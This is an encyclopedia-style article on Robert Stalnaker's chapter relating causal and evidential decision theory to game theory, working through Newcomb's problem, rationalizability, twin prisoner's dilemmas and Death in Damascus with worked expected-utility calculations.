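# Robert Stalnaker's "Game Theory and Decision Theory (Causal and Evidential)"

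## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and Stalnaker's chapter

"Game Theory and Decision Theory (Causal and Evidential)" is a chapter by Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It appeared in October 2018 as the ninth of ten chapters in *Newcomb's Problem*, a volume edited by Arif Ahmed (2018) in Cambridge University Press's series on classic philosophical arguments.

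Decision theory studies how a person should choose when unsure how things will turn out. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what several people do, each trying to anticipate the others. Philosophers have two main rival accounts of rational choice, one causal and one evidential. The two can recommend different choices when a person's choice is evidence about something it does not influence. One person's choice is often evidence of this kind about what other people will choose. In his chapter, Stalnaker examines what place causal decision theory has in game theory, and what games show about decision problems that seem to count against that theory.

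The publisher restricts access to the chapter and no open copy is available, so the only evidence of its contents is three short published descriptions. Jack Spencer, reviewing *Newcomb's Problem*, writes that Stalnaker explores the causal structure of game theory and how games might shed light on unstable problems, in which leaning towards any option is evidence that another would be better. Dmitri Gallow, in a review titled *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, calls the chapter a "fascinating discussion" of how causal decision theory and game theory are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites it for causal decision theory's place in game theory. The three descriptions agree on the topic, but none reports a conclusion. The bibliography of Ahmed's volume also lists three papers on reasoning in games that Stalnaker published between 1996 and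 1999. All ten chapters share that bibliography, so Stalnaker may not have drawn on those papers here, but they are the best open guide to his views on the subject.

### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to general attention in 1969. A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast the choice, then put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was "one box" or left it empty if the forecast was "both". The person knows all of this.

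| | Predictor forecast one box (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking two boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in either column, so it *dominates* taking one, meaning that it does better in every state of the world. But the predictor is reliable, so nearly everyone who takes one box finds $1 million in it, and nearly everyone who takes both finds the opaque box empty. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Spencer cites a later survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Of the roughly 55% who took a side, about 60% would take both boxes and 40% would take one.

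Dominance reasoning is not always reliable, which is part of why the puzzle is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. She mistakenly treats the result as settled, when studying makes her more likely to pass. A theory of choice therefore has to let the probabilities of the states depend on the act. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count.

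### Two ways to calculate expected utility

An act's expected utility is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Evidential decision theory is the view that an act should be judged by how good the world is likely to be, given that it is done. The weights are ordinary conditional probabilities. Write P(S | A) for the probability of state S given act A, and u(A & S) for the value of doing A in state S. Then the evidential value of A, summed over all the states, is

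V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S).

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that value is proportional to money. Then:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential theorist who reasons this way takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. In Gallow's version the predictor is right only 60% of the time, and the theorist expects $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both. With these prizes, the theorist expects more from one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

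Causal decision theory is the view that an act should be judged by what would happen if it were done, holding fixed whatever it cannot influence. If the states are all matters that the act cannot influence, the weights are simply their unconditional probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A & S).

The contents of the opaque box are such a matter, since the predictor filled it or left it empty yesterday. Let q be the person's probability that it is full:

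- U(one box) = q × $1,000,000
- U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy never enters the comparison.

The best-known argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair, because one-boxers mostly faced a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Among people who faced a full box, two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who faced an empty box. Ahmed defends the argument in his chapter of the volume. As Spencer reports it, Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must hold people's opportunities equal, but he counts something as an opportunity for a person deliberating if her confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. By that standard, everybody who meets Newcomb's problem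 has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer objects that one could then improve people's opportunities just by deluding them, for example by convincing the poor that hard work will make them rich. The objection seems good, though an evidential theorist might answer that only well-founded confidence should count.

Some evidential theorists take both boxes. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a person's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and that someone who knows those beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the prediction that the choice could supply. The probability of a full box is then the same whichever act the person chooses, so the evidential formula also favors taking both boxes by $1,000. Critics doubt that people always know their own minds so well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,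 Simon Huttegger has noted that even with such a reconciliation, the two theories may disagree if the predictor knows more about the person's decision-making than the person does. The standard pairing of evidential decision theory with one box therefore assumes that the choice still gives the person evidence about the prediction when they come to make it.

### Stalnaker's letter and what came of it

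Stalnaker contributed to causal decision theory from the start. On 21 May 1972, having just come across Nozick's paper, he sent the philosopher David Lewis a proposal, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). His first reaction to the puzzle was that, assuming no backwards causation, the only rational choice is to take both boxes, because that option dominates. This seemed to conflict with the principle of maximizing expected utility, so he proposed keeping the principle but changing the probabilities in it.

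In place of P(S | A) he put P(A > S), the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case". Four years earlier he had published a theory of such conditionals, on which one is true when its second part holds in the nearest possible world where its first part does. With S₁ to Sₙ as the possible outcomes of an act, the formula in the letter is

u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ).

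Stalnaker's reason was that to deliberate is to compare what will happen if one acts with what would happen if one did something else. A difference between P(S | A) and P(S) shows only that a person takes the act to be evidence for S. If the person is sure that the act does nothing to bring S about, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted, so on this proposal "if I were to take one box, the opaque box would be full" and "if I were to take both, the opaque box would be full" are each exactly as probable as "the opaque box is full". The two acts therefore get the same weights, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, as in the calculation with q above.

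Stalnaker adds in the letter that conditional probability is still the right tool for revising beliefs, so someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. With the 99% predictor, fair odds would be 99 to 1 against a full box. Someone who had taken one box should have bet the other way at the same odds. The two-boxer still has no reason to wish she had taken one box, because that would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box. On Stalnaker's view, then, a person should use one kind of supposition to learn from an act and another to decide whether to do it. A player in a game may need both, since she can learn something from her own inclination about an opponent she cannot influence.

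The proposal also covers cases that mix causation and mere correlation. In the letter, a man deciding whether to smoke thinks two explanations of the link with cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with an inherited nervousness that inclines people to smoke. He cannot find out independently whether he has the genetic disposition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of smokers and 5% of others get cancer under either explanation, and that his choice is no evidence about which explanation is true. Conditional probabilities make smoking look 15 percentage points more dangerous than abstaining. Probabilities of conditionals make it 7.5 points more dangerous, the average of 15 if smoking is the cause and zero if the genetic disposition is. He should weigh the pleasure of smoking against the smaller figure.

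The assumption about backwards causation can be challenged. In the chapter just before Stalnaker's in Ahmed's volume, Huw Price and Yang Liu consider the view that facts about causation depend on facts about rational choice. Spencer explains that, on such a view, taking one box can count as causing the million to be there, in which case causal and evidential theorists both take one box.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal into a full theory. They circulated a discussion paper in January 1976 and published it as *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978). The two kinds are the V and U of the formulas above. V, calculated with conditional probabilities, measures how welcome the news of an act would be. U, calculated with probabilities of conditionals, measures how effective the act is at getting what the agent wants. They argued that U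 is the genuine expected utility. Their paper also contained an early unstable problem, a main source of trouble for the theory.

For simplicity, Gibbard and Harper assumed that every such conditional is true or false, and that when "if I did A, S would hold" is false, "if I did A, S would not hold" is true. This assumption may fail for a coin that nobody tosses. It may be neither true that the coin would have landed heads if tossed nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. Brian Skyrms and Lewis avoided this problem in the early 1980s by defining the states in causal terms. In Lewis's version, each state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does, and the agent weights these hypotheses by their unconditional probabilities. This gives the same answer as Stalnaker's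 formula in Newcomb's problem.

### Terms from game theory

Weighting by unconditional probabilities applies directly to games in which the players move at the same time. No player influences another's move, so each can treat the others' moves as states of the world.

*Notes on Games and Models for Games* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2008), from a course Stalnaker taught at MIT, defines a game in strategic form by its players, the strategies open to each, and the value to each player of every combination of strategies. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well for a player as any alternative, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

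In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a penny at the same moment. If the sides match, the first player wins the other's penny, and if they differ, the second player wins. Each cell of the table lists the first player's gain first.

| | Second player shows heads | Second player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| First player shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

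No cell is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one the loser would have done better by showing the other side. An equilibrium exists only if players may use a *mixed strategy*, a plan that leaves the choice to chance with set probabilities. Let q be the probability that the second player shows heads. The first player expects 2q − 1 pennies from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. These are equal only when q is one half; at any other value the first player has a single best response, which the second player could exploit. The same reasoning applies with the players exchanged, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss their coins fairly. Each then expects to break even, but either could expect the same from simply showing heads while the other keeps tossing, so it takes a further argument to explain why a rational player should randomize.

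In a variant of the game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that resembles Newcomb's problem, each player is good at predicting the other, and both know it. If the first player decides on heads, that is evidence that the second will show tails, and if he decides on tails, it is evidence that she will show heads, though he still has no influence on her penny. If she predicts him correctly nine times in ten, he expects to lose 0.8 of a penny whichever side he chooses, and he will have reason to think the other side would have been better. If he tosses his penny instead and she cannot predict how it will land, his decision is no longer evidence about her penny, and he expects to break even.

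## How players should reason about one another's choices

Causal theorists hold that a player comparing her options should ignore any evidence her own choice gives about her opponent's, while evidential theorists hold that she should use it. Stalnaker built the causal approach into a general account of games in two papers, *On the Evaluation of Solution Concepts* (1994) and a 1996 follow-up.

Game theorists have usually worked with solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium, which pick out certain outcomes of a game as rational. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996) starts from the individual player instead. He holds that choosing rationally in a game is no different from doing so anywhere else, because other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world". Their preferences matter to a player only because they help her predict what others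 will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes his advice to a player who has not yet formed a view of her opponents: "decide what you believe, and then maximize expected utility."

### A model of what players believe

A model of a game, in Stalnaker's sense, has four parts:

- a set of possible worlds, one of them the actual world
- the strategy that each player plays in each world
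- the worlds that each player, in each world, considers possible
- each player's degrees of belief, which are probabilities over those worlds

A player always considers at least one world possible. She is right about her own beliefs and strategy but can be wrong about everything else. Stalnaker allows for such errors because the belief that an opponent is rational is a belief about a matter of fact. *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* points out that if players could never be certain of anything false, they could be certain of an opponent's rationality only if it were a necessary truth.

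Take a game from the encyclopedia entry, with Ann choosing the row and Bob the column. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Three worlds are enough for a model of it. World 1 is the actual one.

| World | Ann plays | Bob plays | Ann is certain of | Bob is certain of |
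|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Center | World 2 | World 3 |
| 2 | Top | Left | World 2 | World 2 |
| 3 | Middle | Center | World 3 | World 3 |

A player is rational in a world if no other strategy has a higher expected utility by her beliefs there. The expected utility of a strategy s is

EU(s) = Σ P(w) × u(s, what the others play in w),

summed over the worlds w that she considers possible. To assess a strategy that she is not playing, she changes her own move in each of those worlds and leaves everyone else's as it was. This is the causal formula for U, with worlds as the states. In world 1, Ann is certain that Bob plays left, so top is worth 3 to her, middle 1 and bottom 0. Bob is certain that Ann plays middle, so center is worth 3 to him, left 1 and right 0. Both are rational in world 1, and the same check shows that both are rational in worlds 2 and 3. In world 1, therefore, the players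 are rational, believe one another rational, believe that they all believe this, and so on without end. That is *common belief* in rationality. They still get only 1 each, in a cell that is not a Nash equilibrium, because each is mistaken about what the other expects.

The formula never uses the probability of Bob's move given a strategy that Ann is not playing. Since she is certain of her own strategy, the usual definition of that conditional probability would require dividing by zero. An evidential theorist has to assess Ann's options while she is still unsure what she will do. Stalnaker's paper also shows how to enlarge any model so that, for every world and every combination of strategies, there is another world where the players choose that combination and have the same beliefs about one another as they do in the first. Such a world can represent what would have happened if Ann had acted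 differently and Bob had not.

Common belief in rationality does rule out some strategies. Right gives Bob a lower payoff than left whatever Ann does, so no beliefs could make it rational. Bottom is Ann's best strategy if she expects Bob to play right. But if she believes that Bob is rational, she expects left or center, and against either of these bottom gives her 0 while top gives her at least 1. After right and bottom are eliminated, no other strategy can be. The strategies that survive this repeated elimination are the rationalizable ones, at least in two-player games.

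In the 1994 paper, Stalnaker proved that the match is exact. If the players are rational and have common, true beliefs about one another's rationality and payoffs, each plays a strategy that survives the elimination. Conversely, for any combination of surviving strategies, there is a model meeting these conditions in which the players choose it. The first claim holds because each strategy played in a world that the common beliefs leave open is a best response to beliefs that give weight only to other strategies played in such worlds. None of these strategies is therefore ever eliminated. Other theorists had proved versions of this result in the late 1980s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some call it the fundamental theorem of the field.

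The theorem depends on comparing strategies causally. It uses the fact that a strategy is a best response to some set of beliefs unless another strategy, possibly a mixed one, does better whatever the other players do. According to the encyclopedia entry, this fact holds only if each player treats the others' choices as independent of her own.

### Independent choices, correlated beliefs

Ann's and Bob's choices can be independent in two senses. They are causally independent if neither influences the other. They are evidentially independent if learning what one of them chose gives no reason to change your confidence about what the other chose. Two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are causally independent but not evidentially independent. If the first toss lands heads, that is some evidence that the coin is biased toward heads, so heads becomes somewhat more likely on the second.

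Stalnaker uses this distinction against the standard definition of rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. For games with three or more players, their definition also requires that no player treat information about one opponent's choice as evidence about another's. Stalnaker thinks that, as a general rule, this requirement could appeal only to someone who "confused causal with evidential reasoning". The rules of the game ensure that the players do not influence one another, but they do not determine what a third person may infer about one player from another. He credits Brian Skyrms with the same point.

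The requirement can matter a great deal. The encyclopedia takes a game from *Intrinsic correlation in games* (Brandenburger and Friedenberg 2008) in which Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and Charles chooses x, y or z. Charles's payoffs are as follows.

| | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

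If Charles thinks "up, left" and "down, right" equally likely and rules out the other two combinations, y is worth 2 to him and x and z are worth 1.5 each, so he should choose y. The stricter definition requires him to treat Ann's and Bob's choices as evidentially independent. One of x and z is then worth 3m, where m is the probability he assigns to Ann's more likely move, and y is worth at most 2m, so y is never rational.

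Ruling out y also limits what Ann and Bob can choose. Up always gives Ann 1, and down gives her 1 only if Bob plays right and Charles plays y. Bob's payoffs have the same pattern, with left as his safe move. Without y, Ann must play up and Bob must play left, so Charles plays x and only one outcome is possible. On Stalnaker's definition, however, every strategy of every player is still rationalizable.

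The payoffs give Charles no reason to expect a correlation, as a defender of the stricter definition could point out, but they give him no reason to expect independence either, and he may know more about Ann and Bob than the table shows. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* mentions two reasons he might have for expecting a correlation: he may think that they are both acting on a shared signal, or that their beliefs are correlated. Stalnaker's argument seems right on this point, and an evidential theorist can accept it too, because Charles is only predicting other people and it does not matter to him whether the link between them is causal. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree when a player's own choice is the evidence about an opponent.

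### Harper's two-by-two game

William Harper, Gibbard's co-author on the 1978 paper, designed a game for that case in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986). The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The column player does best with B1 against A1 and with B2 against A2. If the row player is certain that her opponent will make the best response to whatever she chooses, she expects a payoff of 3 from A1 and 2 from A2. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends A1. Causal decision theory recommends A2 because it gives her a higher payoff whichever column her opponent chooses. If p is her probability for B1, her expected payoff is 3p from A1 and 2 + 8p from A2, which is at least 2 higher.

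Harper uses hypotheses about chance to explain why the payoff of 10 counts in A2's favor even though the row player is certain that she will never see it. She is unsure which strategy, pure or mixed, her opponent is using, and each possibility fixes some chance of B1. Since the players choose independently, that chance is the same whether she plays A1 or A2. Finding that she is about to play A1 can change how confident she is in each hypothesis, but it cannot change the chances within any of them, and A2 does better on every hypothesis. She could remove the two unwanted cells from the table only if she knew that her choice fixed her opponent's chances, and the rules of the game exclude that.

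Harper wants players to make some use of the evidence their own choices give about each other's. If the row player supposes that she has chosen A1, she should be certain that the column player has chosen B1. She then sees that A2 would give her 10 instead of 3, so A1 looks like a mistake as soon as she settles on it. If she supposes that she has chosen A2, she should be certain of B2, and A1 would give her 0 instead of 2. Only A2 still looks best once she has chosen it. This reasoning uses both kinds of supposition from Stalnaker's 1972 letter, one for learning from a choice and the other for making it.

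Harper concludes that evidential decision theory "gets the wrong answer here". He judges it by game theory's own solution, A2 and B2, which a committed evidential theorist need not accept. The game is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor has a motive. The column player gets 10 for a correct forecast and 1 for an incorrect one. The row player's A1 corresponds to taking one box, so anyone who takes one box will probably play A1. But Harper does show that an evidential theorist has to give up the rule of rejecting dominated strategies, which game theorists routinely use, whenever a player's choice is strong enough evidence about her opponents.

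It is also unclear why the row player would be certain of B1 given A1. If the players have common belief in rationality in Stalnaker's sense, the column player expects A2 and plays B2. If the row player chose A1 instead, the column player would be surprised, but she would still have played B2. Believing that her opponent is a good strategist is therefore not enough to make the row player that certain. She would also have to believe that her opponent would foresee even a mistake.

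### Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

A better case for evidential reasoning has two players who are alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who both follow dominance get 1 each when they could have had 3. Suppose Ann and Bob are psychological twins, so similar in character and habits of thought that each expects the other to reach the same decision. Let r be the probability that they choose the same action. For Ann, the evidential value of cooperating is 3r and that of defecting is 4 − 3r, so she should cooperate if r is above two thirds. At r = 0.9, the values are 2.7 and 1.3.

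In a one-off game, this correlation has to come from similarity between the players rather than from strategy. Harper notes that in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure her opponent will respond optimally expects defection whatever she does. She therefore expects the worst payoff if she cooperates, so both causal and evidential decision theory tell her to defect.

Evidential decision theorists argue that Ann should cooperate because twins who reason evidentially do better than twins who defect, and she knows this when she chooses. On their view, it would be strange for her to make a choice that she regards as excellent evidence of a bad result. Functional decision theory also tells twins to cooperate. It says that Ann should choose as if she were deciding what her decision procedure does wherever it runs.

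Causal theorists can reply as they do about rich one-boxers. Cooperating twins do well because each has a cooperative partner, but Ann cannot make Bob cooperative by cooperating herself. Let q be her probability that Bob cooperates. Her causal expected utility is 3q for cooperating and 1 + 3q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. She can be glad that she is inclined to cooperate, since this suggests that Bob is cooperative too, and still have no reason to do it. If she could decide in advance what both of them would be like, she should make them cooperators, but that is not the choice she faces.

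The evidential case for cooperating also requires Ann to remain unsure what Bob will do. If she becomes certain that he will cooperate while it is still open what she will do, her own choice provides no further evidence about his, so defecting is worth 4 and cooperating 3 on either theory. Two people who trust each other completely are in this position, so the argument from twins does not support cooperation between them.

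### Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation

Eells's argument about Newcomb's problem also applies to twins. If whatever makes Ann and Bob alike affects their choices only through their beliefs and desires, Ann can learn about Bob by examining her own beliefs and desires, and she then learns nothing more about him from her choice. This is called the "tickle" defense, after the smoking case, where a person might feel a genetic disposition as an urge to smoke.

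As an invented example, suppose half of all pairs of twins are generous and half are tough. Generous people cooperate 95% of the time and tough people 5% of the time, and within each type the twins' choices are independent. If Ann does not know her type, cooperating raises her probability that Bob cooperates from 50% to 90.5%, and defecting lowers it to 9.5%. The evidential values are about 2.7 for cooperating and 1.3 for defecting. If she knows that she is generous, the probability is 95% whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 3.85. The causal theorist finds the same gap of 1.

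Khan (2023) reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that critics have argued that such attempts to reconcile the two theories fail, but that Simon Huttegger has since reconciled them with a theory of deliberation, which Khan extends. Such theories track how a person's probabilities change as she deliberates, so she doesn't need to know her own mind fully at the start. Huttegger's caveat about predictors who know more than the person deciding also applies to twins. If Bob resembles Ann in a tendency that neither can detect by introspection, such as losing their nerve at the last moment, her choice would still be evidence about his.

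The defense fails for perfect twins. If Ann is certain that Bob will match her choice, no self-knowledge that leaves both options open to her can stop her choice from being evidence about his, because she remains certain that he will match whichever option she takes.

Causal theorists agree with the tickle defense that Ann should defect, but they object to the reason it gives. Ann's influence over Bob doesn't depend on how well she understands herself, so it is hard to see why her self-knowledge should decide whether she ought to defect. The defense also doesn't help those who find cooperation between twins reasonable, because it answers the charge that evidential decision theory gives bad advice by making the theory agree with causal decision theory.

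### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, takes the opposite approach and changes game theory to allow correlated choices. Spohn began with the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. By the usual argument, rational players will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Spohn finds this conclusion too harsh and insists that cooperation must at least be rationally possible. After long thinking otherwise, Spohn decided that the solution was to reconsider the game played once.

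A Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, while a dependency equilibrium allows the players' choices to be correlated. Roughly, each player's choice must be best given what it indicates about the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that Ann and Bob almost certainly both cooperate, and that if they do not, they almost certainly both defect. Ann then expects nearly 3 given that she cooperates and nearly 1 given that she defects. The same is true of Bob, so neither prefers to switch, and mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the game played once. A1 and B1 also form a dependency equilibrium in Harper's game, where the row player compares 3 with 2 and the column player gets 10 either way.

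Spohn recognizes that these equilibria seem to require each player's action to influence the other's, which would be an unintelligible causal loop. Causal theorists can argue that if the players do influence each other, they are not playing the game in the table, where players choose independently, and a causal theorist may advise them to cooperate. If they do not, and the correlation comes from something they have in common, each would still get 1 more by defecting. Dependency equilibria would then describe how evidential reasoners can reach a stable outcome, without showing that they reason well.

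The causal approach can also meet part of Spohn's original concern. Suppose Ann and Bob play the game twice, and Bob is certain Ann will defect throughout. He might adopt the strategy of defecting first and then cooperating only if she has cooperated. He expects to lose nothing by this, since he believes he will never have to cooperate, so the strategy is rational in Stalnaker's sense. If Ann expects that strategy, she should cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, which gives her a total of 4 instead of 2. This is all consistent with common belief in rationality, and neither player treats their own choice as evidence about the other's.

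Stalnaker's own framework reveals a weakness in the reply. His 1996 paper also defines a stricter standard, *perfect rationality*, which requires a player to break ties by considering what she would believe if her actual beliefs turned out to be wrong. Bob does not meet this standard, because if Ann surprised him by cooperating, he would still get 1 more in the second round by defecting. If Ann is certain that Bob is perfectly rational, she has no reason to cooperate in the first round.

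## Unstable decisions treated as games against a predictor

Spencer's account of Stalnaker's chapter does not name the unstable problems Stalnaker discusses. Harper had already linked such problems to game theory in 1986 by treating the predictor in the best-known one as a player with something to win.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took the problem from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, because that is where their appointment was. In the decision problem, Death uses an appointment book that was compiled weeks earlier from very reliable predictions. The man dies only if he is in the city listed in the book.

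Harper assigns dying a utility of −100 and a reprieve a utility of 0. Let q be the man's probability that the book names Damascus. In causal decision theory, the expected utility of staying in Damascus is −100q and that of leaving for Aleppo is −100(1 − q), so he should leave if q is above one half and stay if it is below. But as he grows confident that he will leave, he also grows confident that the book names Aleppo, and then staying looks better. If he decides to stay instead, he grows confident that the book names Damascus, and leaving looks better. An evidential theorist sees no puzzle, because both options are worth about −100.

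Harper rewrote the problem as a game in which Death gains whatever the traveler loses.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler stays in Damascus | −100, +100 | 0, 0 |
| Traveler goes to Aleppo | 0, 0 | −100, +100 |

Apart from the size of the payoffs, this is matching pennies. Death wants the two choices to match and the traveler wants them to differ.

The traveler's choice is unstable because he believes that Death is the better guesser, which is not part of the game's rules. Every strategy in matching pennies is rationalizable, so in a model of the kind Stalnaker uses, the traveler can rationally go to Aleppo if he is certain that Death expects him to stay. But he cannot rationally choose a city while believing that Death has probably foreseen the choice. If he stays with that belief, he is certain of his own strategy, so he expects Death to be in Damascus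 and believes he would do better to leave.

### Ratifiable acts and mixed strategies

A ratifiable act is one that still looks best on the supposition that one has chosen it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea as part of evidential decision theory, and Harper gave it a causal form. Write U(B given A) for the causal expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she had chosen A:

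U(B given A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B & S).

Act A is ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every alternative B. Given that he stays, the traveler is nearly certain that Death is coming to Damascus, so staying is worth about −100 and leaving about 0. Given that he leaves, leaving is worth about −100 and staying about 0, so neither choice is ratifiable.

Now suppose the traveler can choose a city by tossing a fair coin, and Death can foresee the toss but not how it lands. Tossing is worth −50 wherever Death goes. If the traveler thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, going directly to either one is also worth −50. No option is then better than tossing, so the mixed strategy is ratifiable.

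That last belief needs a reason, because Death does equally well in either city against a fair coin. If the traveler thought that Death always goes to Damascus when he foresees a toss, the traveler would do better to go straight to Aleppo. Like any Nash equilibrium, this one requires a particular strategy from each player, and the traveler's decision to toss determines only his own.

Harper also considers a traveler who gains 5 by staying in Damascus, where he can visit his mother. Tossing a fair coin now guarantees him −47.5. But the toss is a best response only if he gives Death a 52.5% chance of being in Damascus, since otherwise one of the cities is better. Harper says that the traveler's deliberation would still end with him equally likely to choose either city. That seems wrong if he takes Death to be a nearly perfect predictor. His confidence that Death will be in Damascus then follows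 his confidence that he will be there himself, and the two cities are equally good only when both are 52.5%.

Reed Richter had used a game between two partners to argue that instability counts against causal decision theory. Each partner chooses A or B and expects the other to make the same choice. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 100 if they choose differently and −1,000 if both choose B. Richter thought it obvious that one should choose A, but A is not ratifiable, because someone who expects their partner to choose A would get 100 from B. Harper replies that the right choice is a mixed strategy that selects A with a probability of about 0.924. If both partners use it and their chance devices are independent, each has an expected payoff of 16.8, compared with 10 if both choose A. An evidential theorist should agree, because no other mixture has a higher expected payoff when both partners use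 it.

The traveler may not need a coin. In Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation, he keeps adjusting his inclinations as he learns from them until he is evenly divided between the cities. Harper describes such a person as having "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device".

Other causal theorists are wary of relying on mixtures. Paul Weirich imagined a case in which Death punishes anyone who randomizes. Joyce adds that people can often go back on a decision to obey a coin once they see how it lands. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Armendt warns against "solving" a problem by adding an option to it.

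### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds the option explicitly. For a small fee, the traveler can let a coin decide where he goes, and Death cannot predict how it will land. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*, assigns survival a value of 10, death a value of 0 and the fee a cost of d. An evidential theorist expects a value near 0 from choosing either city and 5 − d from tossing the coin, so she pays the fee.

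A causal theorist does not choose the coin. If the traveler thinks the two cities equally dangerous, going straight to either is worth 5, and the coin is worth 5 − d. If he thinks one city is more dangerous, the other is worth more than 5, so going there is still better than using the coin. Whatever he believes about Death, the coin is never his best option, although he knows that almost everyone who chooses a city without the coin dies.

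If the traveler can randomize privately, causal decision theory's advice not to buy the coin is sound, since he gets the same even chance of survival without paying for it. Ahmed's objection depends on Death being able to foresee whatever determines the traveler's choice when he doesn't buy the coin.

### Frustrating Boxes

Spencer's review, *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, presents a similar case with a safe option, adapted from one that Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2019. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. If the predictor forecast that she would take a particular box, the $100 is in the other box. If the predictor forecast that she would take the envelope, it tossed a coin to decide which box to fill.

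Let a be her probability that the money is in box A. Box A is worth $100a and box B $100(1 − a), so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and the $40 envelope is never her best option. At even odds, causal decision theory permits taking either box and forbids taking the envelope. But people who take a box almost always get nothing, and those who take the envelope always get $40.

This case is harder for causal theorists than Newcomb's problem. There, they can reply that one-boxers get rich because they were lucky in the options they faced, but here everyone faces one full box, one empty box and an envelope containing $40. Spencer argues that the case meets both causal and evidential standards of equal opportunity, so luck in the options they faced cannot explain the success of people who take the envelope.

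Treating the predictor as an opponent gives part of an answer. If the agent can pick a box at random and the predictor cannot foresee which one, she expects $50, so she should leave the envelope. But according to the records of past players, the predictor nearly always foresaw which box they would choose.

### Joyce's defense

Causal theorists often reply that their critics apply the theory's advice at the wrong time. Armendt makes this reply to Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. If h is her probability that she would hit, shooting is worth 20h − 10.

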